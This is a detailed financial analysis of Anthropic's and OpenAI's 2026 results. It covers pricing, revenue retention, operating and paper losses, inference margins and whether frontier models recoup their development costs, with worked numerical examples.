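|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 million | $100 | $10 | $90 |
| After the cut | 587 million | $117 | $59 | $59 |

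Revenue rises by 17%, but profit falls by about a third because the company has to produce almost six times as many tokens. It would need to at least halve its cost per token to come close to its old profit.

Luna's price cut attracted users. Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter in the week ending 18 August, while Claude Opus 5 was ninth. The rankings are based on tokens, so they don't show whether revenue rose. OpenAI's business revenue grew by 32% in July, before the cuts could have had much effect.

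### Why Anthropic's customers spend nine times as much

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900% in its prospectus, meaning that customers who were already buying from it a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. In the first quarter of 2026, the figure was 500%.

Customers who started small have a large effect on this number. In this invented example, nine firms were only testing Claude a year ago and one was already using it widely:

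| | Spending a year ago | Spending now | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine firms testing Claude | $10,000 each | $140,000 each | 14-fold |
| One established customer | $60,000 | $90,000 | 1.5-fold |
| All ten | $150,000 | $1,350,000 | 9-fold |

The retention rate is 900%, even though the one established customer increased its spending by only half. The other nine firms can't easily repeat their 14-fold growth, which would take each one's spending to almost $2 million. If all ten increased their spending by half next year, the rate would fall to 150%, which would still be strong for an ordinary software company. Lorica also attributes Anthropic's figure to customers' low initial spending.

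Even so, many customers now spend large amounts. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic. They spent an average of $2.2 million each and $26.1 billion in total, or 74% of its revenue. About 1,900 customers spent more than $1 million and 250 spent $10 million or more, according to 许. But Anthropic's customers among the 500 largest US companies spend only about 0.1% of their operating costs on its services, or less than $8 per employee a month. Analysts at SemiAnalysis take this as a sign that spending could grow a lot. It also means that most large companies haven't yet had to decide whether AI is worth a major part of their budget.

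### Complaints about AI bills

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported that companies were starting to worry about their AI bills. Sam Altman called corporate concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% said AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month, which would be about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue that quarter. It's possible, but Axios heard the claim second-hand and didn't name the client.

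Ordinary bills are far smaller, but they have grown even though tokens became cheaper. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day. A later version of the page puts it at about $13 per day of use, or $150 to $250 a month, with 90% of users below $30 a day.

The cost of using agents is also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that one attempt at a programming task can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another attempt at the same task. Attempts that cost more weren't reliably more successful, so a finance department can't tell from the size of a bill how much useful work it paid for. The expensive attempts often involved opening and editing the same files repeatedly. Models consistently guessed too low when asked to predict their own token use.

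Firms differ widely in how much they will spend on AI coding tools. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a developer at a games studio with about 5,000 employees that hadn't adopted Claude Code because $200 a month per developer seemed too expensive. An engineer at another company said it was spending hundreds of dollars a day on AI for each of its most active developers. Managers had said the budget wasn't a concern for now, but the engineer expected this to change once the finance department noticed.

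### Have customers cut their spending?

The concern that Anthropic's customers could leave at any time is reasonable, because at the end of September they had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, according to Sacra. That is about two months of sales at October's annualized revenue of $80 billion.

Customers as a group haven't cut back so far. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, after the complaints that Axios reported. But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and the dollar increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

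Some of that slowdown probably came from customers choosing competitors. Mowshowitz blames it mainly on Anthropic's models becoming less attractive relative to OpenAI's, and also mentions that AI use may fall in summer. OpenAI's growth sped up from 18% in the second quarter to around 50% in the third, which would be surprising if businesses were cutting their AI budgets everywhere, but OpenAI's total includes consumers, so it doesn't measure business demand alone.

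Spending growth seems to have slowed more among Anthropic's largest customers than among the rest. The top five brought in about 25% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share in the second quarter was also 29%, their spending grew by about 6% in the third quarter, while everyone else's grew by more than 60%. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages are rounded and the five largest customers may have changed.

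Individual customers can leave quickly. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. OpenAI has also been offering discounts to Anthropic's business customers, who can use those offers to ask Anthropic for lower prices without leaving.

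## What the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.03 for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI spent at least $2.09. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the spring.

| $ billion, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI: adjusted operating result | −7.0 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
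| OpenAI: adjusted margin | −123% | −150% | −109% |
| Anthropic: revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic: adjusted operating result | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic: adjusted margin | −12% | 19% | 15% |
| Anthropic: operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's adjusted result excludes share-based pay and charitable contributions, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's adjusted losses for the second and third quarters come from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's first-quarter figure is its reported operating loss of $9.3 billion minus $2.3 billion of share-based pay. This assumes that OpenAI adjusts its results in roughly the same way as Anthropic.

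Anthropic's figures are more reliable because a company that misstates its results in a prospectus can be sued, but its 2026 figures are still unaudited. Its first prospectus, from 26 October, covered results only to the end of June, so early reports relied on leaked third-quarter figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% adjusted margin. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, put them at $16.956 billion and 15%.

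### OpenAI's operating losses

The most detailed record of OpenAI's finances is its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. Ed Zitron, a journalist and one of the AI industry's harshest critics, published figures from them that the Financial Times verified, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on first-quarter 2026 figures that OpenAI gave its shareholders.

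| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 5.7 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 3.5 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 2.02 | 7.30 | 2.9 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 8.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 9.3 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% | 39% |

Research and development cost more than OpenAI's revenue in all three periods, but OpenAI would have lost money even without it. In 2025, the cost of revenue plus spending on sales, marketing and administration came to $14.8 billion, $1.7 billion more than revenue. That gap fell from 26% of revenue in 2024 to 13% in 2025 and 12% in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI is therefore getting closer to covering its costs other than research and development, though progress was slow in early 2026.

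Excluding pay in shares, OpenAI's costs rose by about $4.1 billion from the first quarter to the second, and again from the second to the third. Revenue grew by $1.0 billion and then by $3.3 billion, so the third quarter was much better for OpenAI even though its loss grew. Dina cites reports that attribute the improvement to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents.

### Different figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss

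Press reports have put OpenAI's 2025 loss at $20.9 billion, $38.5 billion, $60.4 billion and about $8 billion. The first three come from the same accounts:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Revaluation of convertible interests and warrants | + 41.55 |
| Interest and other items, net | − 2.12 |
| Net loss of the whole group | 60.35 |
| Part of the loss belonging to other owners | − 21.82 |
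| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.53 |

The revaluation is a loss on paper, which OpenAI recorded because investors' rights to its shares had become more valuable.

The $21.82 billion deduction divides the loss among owners, so it doesn't reduce the cost of running the business. A group of companies normally reports the whole loss of a subsidiary it controls, then subtracts the part that belongs to the subsidiary's other owners.

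The $8 billion figure is harder to explain. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) describes it as the loss without the revaluation and a better reflection of the underlying business. But removing the revaluation from the group's net loss leaves $18.8 billion. Getting from $38.5 billion to $8 billion would require removing about $30 billion, perhaps the part of the revaluation that fell on OpenAI's own shareholders. If so, the $8 billion excludes the other owners' share of the operating loss. The operating loss of $20.9 billion is the best measure of what it cost to run OpenAI in 2025.

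Reports of OpenAI's gross margin also disagree. The audited accounts imply an increase from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, while The Information reported a fall from 40% to 33%. A 33% margin in 2025 would mean $8.8 billion in cost of revenue, $1.3 billion more than in the audited accounts, but a 40% margin in 2024 would mean $0.4 billion less. Including one type of cost in only one set of figures therefore can't explain both gaps. OpenAI may have used a different definition of gross margin for investors, or the earlier figures may have been preliminary. The audited figures are a better guide to the trend, and they show a large improvement in 2025.

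### Anthropic's profitable quarter and the loss that followed

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) lists the company's results for the first half of 2026, including $16.286 billion in revenue and a $693 million operating loss. Subtracting the second quarter gives the first:

| $ billion, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
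|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | almost 10 |
| All other costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | about 7.5 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | about $1.70 |

The last row is a measure that Anthropic calls compute efficiency. It was only $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. It tripled over the next six months, then fell in the third quarter of 2026. The second quarter was the only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

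Anthropic gives two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than computing booked years ahead, and it had $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. The $5.0 billion is the full price of that computing, though Deutscher calls it a charge, a word that suggests an extra cost. Anthropic would have had to pay much of it even under long-term contracts. To take a made-up figure, if short-term computing cost 50% more than long-term computing, the premium would be $1.7 billion.

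Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. That is 8.5% of revenue, almost the same margin as the quarter before. But the adjusted margin, which leaves out donations in both quarters, fell from 19% to 15%. The two comparisons differ because of share-based pay. Anthropic's adjustments other than the donation program came to about $1.1 billion in the third quarter, compared with $1.2 billion for all adjustments in the second. Because revenue grew, these adjustments were a smaller share of it, which made up for the more expensive computing.

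Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic expects to replace the short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. The margin should then recover, unless demand outgrows Anthropic's plans and it again needs extra computing at short notice.

Anthropic also earns interest on money it has raised from investors. Kedrosky (2026) points out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that this interest came to $1.1 billion in the first half of the year, more than the company's operating loss. The interest will disappear as Anthropic spends the money, so it doesn't show whether selling AI is profitable.

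The company's cash flow was better than its operating result. In the first half, it had about $3.45 billion left from its operating cash flow after spending only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. OpenAI, by contrast, used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter alone.

### Why Anthropic's net loss is so large

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and another $23.3 billion for the third quarter. The total of $104 billion is about three times what the company spent on running the business in those nine months, because most of the loss did not come from spending.

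Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and investors lend it $5 billion through notes that will convert into 1% of its shares, also worth $5 billion. A year later the company is worth $1 trillion, and the same 1% is worth $10 billion. Under the accounting rules for such notes, this rise in value increases the company's recorded debt to the investors by $5 billion, and the company reports a $5 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid them anything and they will still get the same 1%.

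Revaluations of this kind accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026, or 90%. The operating loss was $0.7 billion, and the remaining $7.7 billion came from other items unrelated to operations. Mowshowitz argues that investors should ignore the revaluation loss because the notes had in effect already become shares. That is right as far as the business is concerned. The notes do give their holders part of the company, but the other owners accepted that when they agreed to the terms.

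Reports on 2025 showed the same confusion. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, quotes a Reuters article that used Anthropic's $42 billion net loss in 2025 to show how much its ambitions would cost. But Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, and its quarterly figures imply that it spent about $7.4 billion on computing, so its business was far too small to lose $42 billion from operations. Notes that became shares when Anthropic went public in November (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)) will no longer cause such losses.

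OpenAI's quarterly results have the same problem. Its net loss of $21.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 included $12.4 billion of non-cash revaluations.

### The 85% inference margin

After Anthropic published its prospectus, analysts began to say it earned an 85% margin on inference. That figure isn't in the income statement, which combines all computing, including training, in one line. According to 许, the 85% is SemiAnalysis's own measure, and the firm also calculates a "compute margin" of 41%. But a SemiAnalysis analyst, Joey Brookhart, said Anthropic had provided figures on compute margins, and Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, treats the 85% as Anthropic's own margin. SemiAnalysis may therefore have started from information about how Anthropic divides its computing. Either way, the 2026 figure is unaudited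 and depends on that division.

Applying the 85% to the second quarter shows how it can be consistent with an operating margin of 8%:

| Second quarter of 2026 | $ billion | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.56 | 100% |
| Computing for paying customers | −1.73 | 85% |
| All other computing | −3.82 | 52% |
| Pay in shares and charitable contributions | −1.22 | 41% |
| Everything else | −3.81 | 8% |

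If the margin is right, less than a third of Anthropic's computing went to paying customers. The rest covered training, experiments, free users and any idle capacity. "Everything else" includes salaries paid in cash, marketing, offices and the cloud companies' share of the sales they handle.

The inference margin is useful for deciding whether to accept another customer. If Anthropic has spare computing capacity, an extra dollar of sales costs it about 15 cents in computing, plus whatever a cloud company keeps. The margin doesn't show whether the company is profitable, because it leaves out the cost of developing new models.

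SemiAnalysis's 41% is much closer to what the accounts show. In the third quarter, about 41% of revenue was left after almost $10 billion of computing, so SemiAnalysis's figure probably counts all computing. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, had estimated before the filing that Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter was about 44%. That is 8 points lower than what was left after all computing in that quarter, and 41 points lower than the inference margin. The 85% inference margin doesn't mean that Anthropic is more profitable than most software companies, whose gross margins are 60 to 80%, because software companies don't leave out the cost of serving free users as easily and don't have to spend a third of their revenue on other computing.

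### Revenue per megawatt

Companies often measure data centres by the electricity they use, because power limits how many chips they can run. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's inference revenue has risen from about $16 million per megawatt last year to more than $60 million, according to 许. These seem to be annual rates. The analysts attribute the increase to better hardware, more efficient software and more capable models, which customers will pay more to use.

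These figures allow a check of the 85% against an outside estimate of costs. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre costs $38 million per megawatt to build and $0.9 million per megawatt a year to run. If the building and its chips last five years, the total is about $8.5 million per megawatt a year.

| | Last year | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Inference revenue per megawatt | $16 million | $60 million |
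| Cost per megawatt | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Margin | 47% | 86% |

The calculated current margin is almost exactly the same as SemiAnalysis's, and last year's is close to the 40% gross margin that Anthropic expected for 2025. But Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its costs also include the owners' profit. If it pays 50% more than the data centre costs, the current margin falls to 79%. With a lifetime of three years instead of five, the annual cost would be $13.6 million and the margin 77%.

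At $60 million of revenue per megawatt, Anthropic would need about 1.3 gigawatts to produce October's annualized revenue of $80 billion. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis said in October that the company had less than 5 gigawatts in total. These figures are consistent with paying customers using between a quarter and a third of its computing. But the revenue per megawatt and the 85% both come from SemiAnalysis, so they may share the same errors.

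### SemiAnalysis's case and Zitron's

Analysts at SemiAnalysis think the prospectus proves that Anthropic has an excellent business. They put its incremental gross margin at about 90% and its incremental operating margin at 40%, so 40 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became operating profit. Brookhart compared this with the best cloud companies.

The second quarter supports the 40%. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion from the first quarter and the operating result improved by $2.6 billion, which is 39% of the increase. In the third quarter, the same calculation gives a completely different answer:

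| | First to second quarter | Second to third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in revenue | $6.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Change in operating result | +$2.6 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Incremental operating margin | 39% | −29% |
| Incremental adjusted margin | about 41% | about 6% |

Even excluding donations and share-based pay, only about 6 cents of each additional dollar of Anthropic's revenue became profit in the third quarter. Most of the rest paid for computing costs, which rose by about $4.4 billion. In July, SemiAnalysis had forecast a profit of more than $1 billion for the quarter. Anthropic reported a loss, but the forecast would have been right without the donation charge.

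Zitron made the opposite case in May, after reports that Anthropic expected its first quarterly operating profit. *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, published in Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, argued that Anthropic had chosen a quarter in which it was getting some of its computing unusually cheaply. At full price, Zitron wrote, Anthropic would again have "costs that linearly increase with its revenue growth". Zitron also doubted that Anthropic could have made its services profitable in six months, because The Information had reported that inference had cost it 23% more than planned.

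The third-quarter results partly support Zitron. Computing costs rose by about 80% while revenue rose by 47%, and the profit disappeared. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month. A full quarter at that price costs $3.75 billion, so if Anthropic paid much less in the spring, this contract could account for most of the extra cost.

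The second-quarter profit probably depended on cheap computing. If computing had taken the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, about 59%, it would have cost $1.3 billion more, turning the $974 million profit into a loss of about $0.3 billion.

But that would still be a loss of less than 3% of revenue, and the rest of Zitron's argument doesn't fit the accounts. If computing costs rose in line with revenue, revenue per dollar of computing would stay the same. Instead, it rose from $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to about $1.70 in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was paying the high short-term prices. Anthropic's largest cost therefore grew much more slowly than its sales. The ratio doesn't show how much cheaper it became to serve customers, because it also rises when training takes up a smaller share of the computing.

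The economist Brad DeLong came to a similar conclusion about SemiAnalysis's July analysis. He described Anthropic's finances as partly a kind of shell game, in which other companies own the hardware and Anthropic takes the margin, but he didn't think the profit came mainly from creative accounting. Owning so little hardware became a drawback in the third quarter, when Anthropic needed more and had to pay what the owners charged.

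### Where companies record the same costs

OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins are hard to compare because companies can record the same costs in different places. Three accounting choices matter most, and none changes operating profit in dollars.

**Free users.** OpenAI's cost of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $3.5 billion, mainly for inference. If free users accounted for 40 to 50% of it, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated for inference in 2025, counting their share as marketing would raise OpenAI's gross margin from 39% to between 63% and 69%. That range is the closest available equivalent to Anthropic's 85%, and it suggests that Anthropic earns more on each dollar from paying customers. This would not be surprising, because OpenAI sells more of its computing through flat-price subscriptions and has cut prices aggressively.

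Sevilla and colleagues suspected that OpenAI already recorded some of this inference as marketing in the first half of 2025. The audited accounts suggest that it can't have been much of the total. Microsoft, which supplied most of the computing behind OpenAI's products that year, charged it $17.2 billion:

| Where OpenAI recorded Microsoft's charges in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 10.59 |
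| Cost of revenue | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.53 |
| Administration | 0.04 |

If free users accounted for 40 to 50% of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue, they cost at least $3 billion. The Microsoft charges that OpenAI recorded under sales and marketing are less than a fifth of that. Unless other suppliers served many of the free users, OpenAI recorded most of their inference costs as cost of revenue, so its 43% gross margin for 2025 already reflects them.

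**Serving and research.** The same chips can answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run experiments at night, so a company has to decide how to divide their cost between the two. If OpenAI had assigned 10% of Microsoft's research charges to serving customers, its 2025 gross margin would have been 35% instead of 43%. An auditor checks that the division is reasonable and consistent, but the company still has room for judgement.

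Anthropic's income statement reports all computing together, without dividing it between cost of revenue and other expenses. Its second-quarter gross margin could be anywhere from 52%, if all computing counts as cost of revenue, to 85%, if only inference for paying customers does. The 85% figure implies that 31% of Anthropic's computing served paying customers. OpenAI recorded 35% of Microsoft's charges as cost of revenue, which probably includes the cost of serving most free users. The 31% is therefore plausible, though outsiders can't confirm it.

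**Sales through cloud companies.** Anthropic counts the full price of its sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only part of it. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts that part at about 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

The choice moves the gross margin and the operating margin in opposite directions. In the example from the start, a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and computing costs $40:

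| | Counting the full price | Counting only the model maker's part |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Computing | $40 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Cloud company's part, as an expense | $20 | |
| Left after both | $40 | $40 |
| As a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

Anthropic's method therefore makes its gross margin look better and its operating margin look worse. It also increases reported revenue, which affects which company seems to be ahead. The press reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion under Anthropic's method and $50 billion under OpenAI's own. Increasing OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion gives about $14 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion. OpenAI's adjusted loss would still be $10.9 billion, but that would be 78% of revenue instead of 109%.

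The comparison can also be made by adjusting Anthropic's revenue. About 48% of it comes through cloud companies, according to 许. If that share held in the third quarter and Anthropic counted only 20% of that revenue, its total would be about $10.4 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's. That is probably too low, since the split varies between partnerships and Anthropic is likely to keep much more than 20%. Anthropic was ahead in the third quarter under either method, by between $0.4 billion and $7 billion.

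## Whether a model earns back the cost of developing it

Anthropic may have kept 85 cents of each dollar its paying customers spent in the second quarter, but that doesn't show whether its models were good investments. A company spends most of a model's cost before the first customer uses it. It then has a limited time to earn the money back, because customers move on when something better comes out. The model pays for itself only if

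lifetime revenue × inference margin ≥ cost of final training + share of research and failed experiments

Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop, with $60 million for the final training run and $40 million for its share of research. It brings in $20 million a month at an inference margin of 50%, so the company has $10 million a month left after inference costs and recovers the $100 million in ten months. If a rival releases a better model after six months and all the customers leave, the company loses $40 million, even though the model earned more than it cost to run.

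This is a minimum, because the inference margin doesn't include the cost of free users, salespeople and offices. The share of research spending assigned to the model is also partly a choice. A failed experiment can save the company from repeating a mistake on later models, and there is no set rule for how much of its cost belongs to each of them.

### Each model as a company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that yearly accounts give the wrong impression of an AI company and that it makes more sense to treat each model as a business of its own. Amodei explained this with round numbers in Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, a podcast interview from August 2025. A company spends $100 million on a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. Each new model costs ten times as much as the one before and again brings in twice its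 cost:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the previous year's model | 0 | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of training the next model | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Company's result | −$100 million | −$800 million | −$8 billion |

The first two models together made a profit of $1.1 billion, but the company lost $8.9 billion over the three years. The losses grow because the company is always developing a model that costs ten times as much as the one it is selling.

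In this example, each model earns twice what it cost, but in the same year the company spends ten times that cost on the next one, so it loses eight times the cost of the current model. To break even, the current model would have to earn ten times its cost. Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year. If the cost of each new model grew at that rate instead, the company would still lose money, but only twice the cost of the current model.

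The example treats all revenue as profit. If a model earns twice what it cost to train, its inference margin has to be at least 50% to pay for the training. The next table shows the profit or loss on the 2023 model, in millions of dollars, if its revenue arrives evenly over the year and stops when customers leave:

| Inference margin | Customers stay 12 months | 8 months | 4 months | Months needed to break even |
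|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | +70 | +13 | −43 | 7 |
| 60% | +20 | −20 | −60 | 10 |
| 40% | −20 | −47 | −73 | 15 |

If the company also assigned $50 million of research and failed experiments to the model, it would take 50% longer to break even in every row. Even at an 85% margin, breaking even would take almost 11 months.

The example ends in 2025, before the $10 billion model has earned anything. What happens next depends on whether customers want ten times as much again:

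| 2026 | Revenue from the $10 billion model | Spent on the next model | Result for the year | Total since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion | −$88.9 billion |
| Revenue grows, but training costs level off | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| Revenue only doubles | $4 billion | $10 billion | −$6 billion | −$14.9 billion |

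Amodei mentioned something like the second row as a possible ending, in which training reaches a practical limit and companies collect the profits from their last generation of models. The third row shows the weakness of the argument. The first two models each earned back twice their cost, but a single disappointing one loses $6 billion, more than five times their combined profit. When each model costs ten times as much as the previous one, past success is weak evidence that the whole series will be profitable.

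Amodei's figures were an illustration, so they can't show whether real models earn back their cost. That requires data about an actual model.

### GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues made the most detailed public attempt, using press reports and OpenAI's own statements. They couldn't separate GPT-5's revenue from that of OpenAI's other models, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. This included ChatGPT subscriptions, API sales and older models such as GPT-4o. They estimated:

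| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference, for free and paying users | −4.3 |
| Gross profit | 1.8 |
| Staff outside research | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Offices, legal and administration | −0.2 |
| Result before research | −0.1 |

The gross margin is about 30%, with a 90% interval of 25% to 45%. The margin before research is about −5%, but could be anywhere from −30% to 10%. The largest uncertainties include how much of OpenAI's stock compensation went to people who keep products running (assumed to be 40%) and how much the company spent on marketing. These estimates exclude the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft under their partnership. Including it would make the margin before research clearly negative.

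OpenAI spent about $5.3 billion on research between April 2025, when it released o3, its previous leading reasoning model, and GPT-5's launch in August. If all of that counts as the cost of developing GPT-5, the model's gross profit covered only about a third of it in four months. At the same monthly profit, it would have needed about a year to cover the full cost.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public later, and they differ from these estimates in two ways. OpenAI's gross margin was higher (43%), and it spent $19.2 billion on research instead of the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues had assumed. Keeping the rest of their method gives a similar answer:

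| | Original estimate | With audited figures |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit during GPT-5's four months | $1.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Research in the four months before | $5.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Share of research earned back | 34% | 39% |

GPT-5 also falls short of earning back its research cost if free users are excluded. According to press reports cited in the analysis, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2025 inference budget on paying users, which implies an inference margin of around 66%. At that margin, GPT-5 would have contributed $4 billion, or 60% of the audited research cost.

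The choice of April as the starting point is more debatable. Some of the reasoning methods in GPT-5 came from earlier work on o1 and o3, and counting that work would raise GPT-5's cost. But some of what OpenAI learned that spring probably helped it build later models, and assigning part of the spending to those models would lower the cost. Sevilla and colleagues tried a longer period that also included GPT-5.2's first three months. Gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but development costs rose to at least $7 billion. At February's rate of $700 million a month, earning the remaining $3 billion would have taken more than four months, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within two months.

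They don't conclude that GPT-5 was a mistake, because it attracted customers and investors and part of its development will benefit later models. They compare leading models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

### The same test on Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts are more favourable than OpenAI's on this question. The table uses SemiAnalysis's inference margin of 85% to separate the cost of computing for paying customers from other computing costs. It then compares each quarter's earnings with the previous quarter's other computing costs, a rough version of the test applied to GPT-5. Sacra puts total computing and infrastructure costs in the third quarter at $9.863 billion.

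| $ billion, 2026 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Left after serving paying customers | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Costs other than computing | −5.0 | −7.7 |
| Other computing, previous quarter | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| Left over | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Other computing, same quarter | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Reported operating result | 1.0 | −0.6 |

By this measure, Anthropic's models earned back the cost of developing them in both quarters, with several billion dollars left over. The company reported a loss in the third quarter because its spending on computing that didn't serve customers almost doubled, which is the pattern Amodei described. Part of that increase came from the high price of short-term computing, though, so Anthropic didn't necessarily do almost twice as much research.

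The result depends on an outside estimate of the inference margin, and the actual margin may have changed from quarter to quarter. The third-quarter surplus disappears if the margin that quarter was below about 68%. The margin could have fallen that far, since Anthropic was paying more for computing, but that would be a very large drop in three months. The one-quarter delay is also a simplification, because Anthropic may have started work on some models much earlier. It spent less on computing then, so a longer delay would increase the surplus.

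### How long models keep their customers

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best evidence so far on how long a model keeps selling. Models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion, while older models brought in at most $3.4 billion.

Azeem Azhar takes this as a sign that new models drive the company's growth (*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, 2026). But Lorica worries that customers leave old models so quickly that each expensive generation has to create enough new demand to justify its cost.

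Comparing the third quarter with the first helps separate the two effects. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was $4.7 billion, and nearly all of it must have come from models that counted as old by September. By the third quarter, sales of those models had fallen by $1.3 billion, or more than 25% (about 15% a quarter), while the company's total revenue had more than tripled. The fall was only about a tenth of what the new models brought in. Most of the new models' revenue was therefore additional spending, so Azhar's reading fits the totals better.

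That doesn't prove the new models caused all the additional spending. Businesses were adopting AI agents quickly in 2026, and many would have bought more of the old models if nothing better had been available. Anthropic also usually changes the default model in its own products after a release, so some customers switch without choosing to.

Lower costs give customers another reason to move to a newer model. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that a task costs customers 40% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. A customer who switches and does no extra work therefore brings in 40% less revenue, so Anthropic needs customers who switch to run two-thirds more tasks to keep its sales level.

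Companies often build several releases on one large training run, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A customer who moves from one release to the next is still paying for the same run. The 80% figure therefore exaggerates how fast Anthropic's spending on training loses its value, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

Customers can also stay with a company much longer than with any of its models. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last longer. Claude Code, for example, is now part of the systems that many companies use to test and release software and to check that it follows the rules, so replacing it takes more work than choosing another model from a menu. This protects Anthropic's revenue as long as it has a good new model for those customers to move to.

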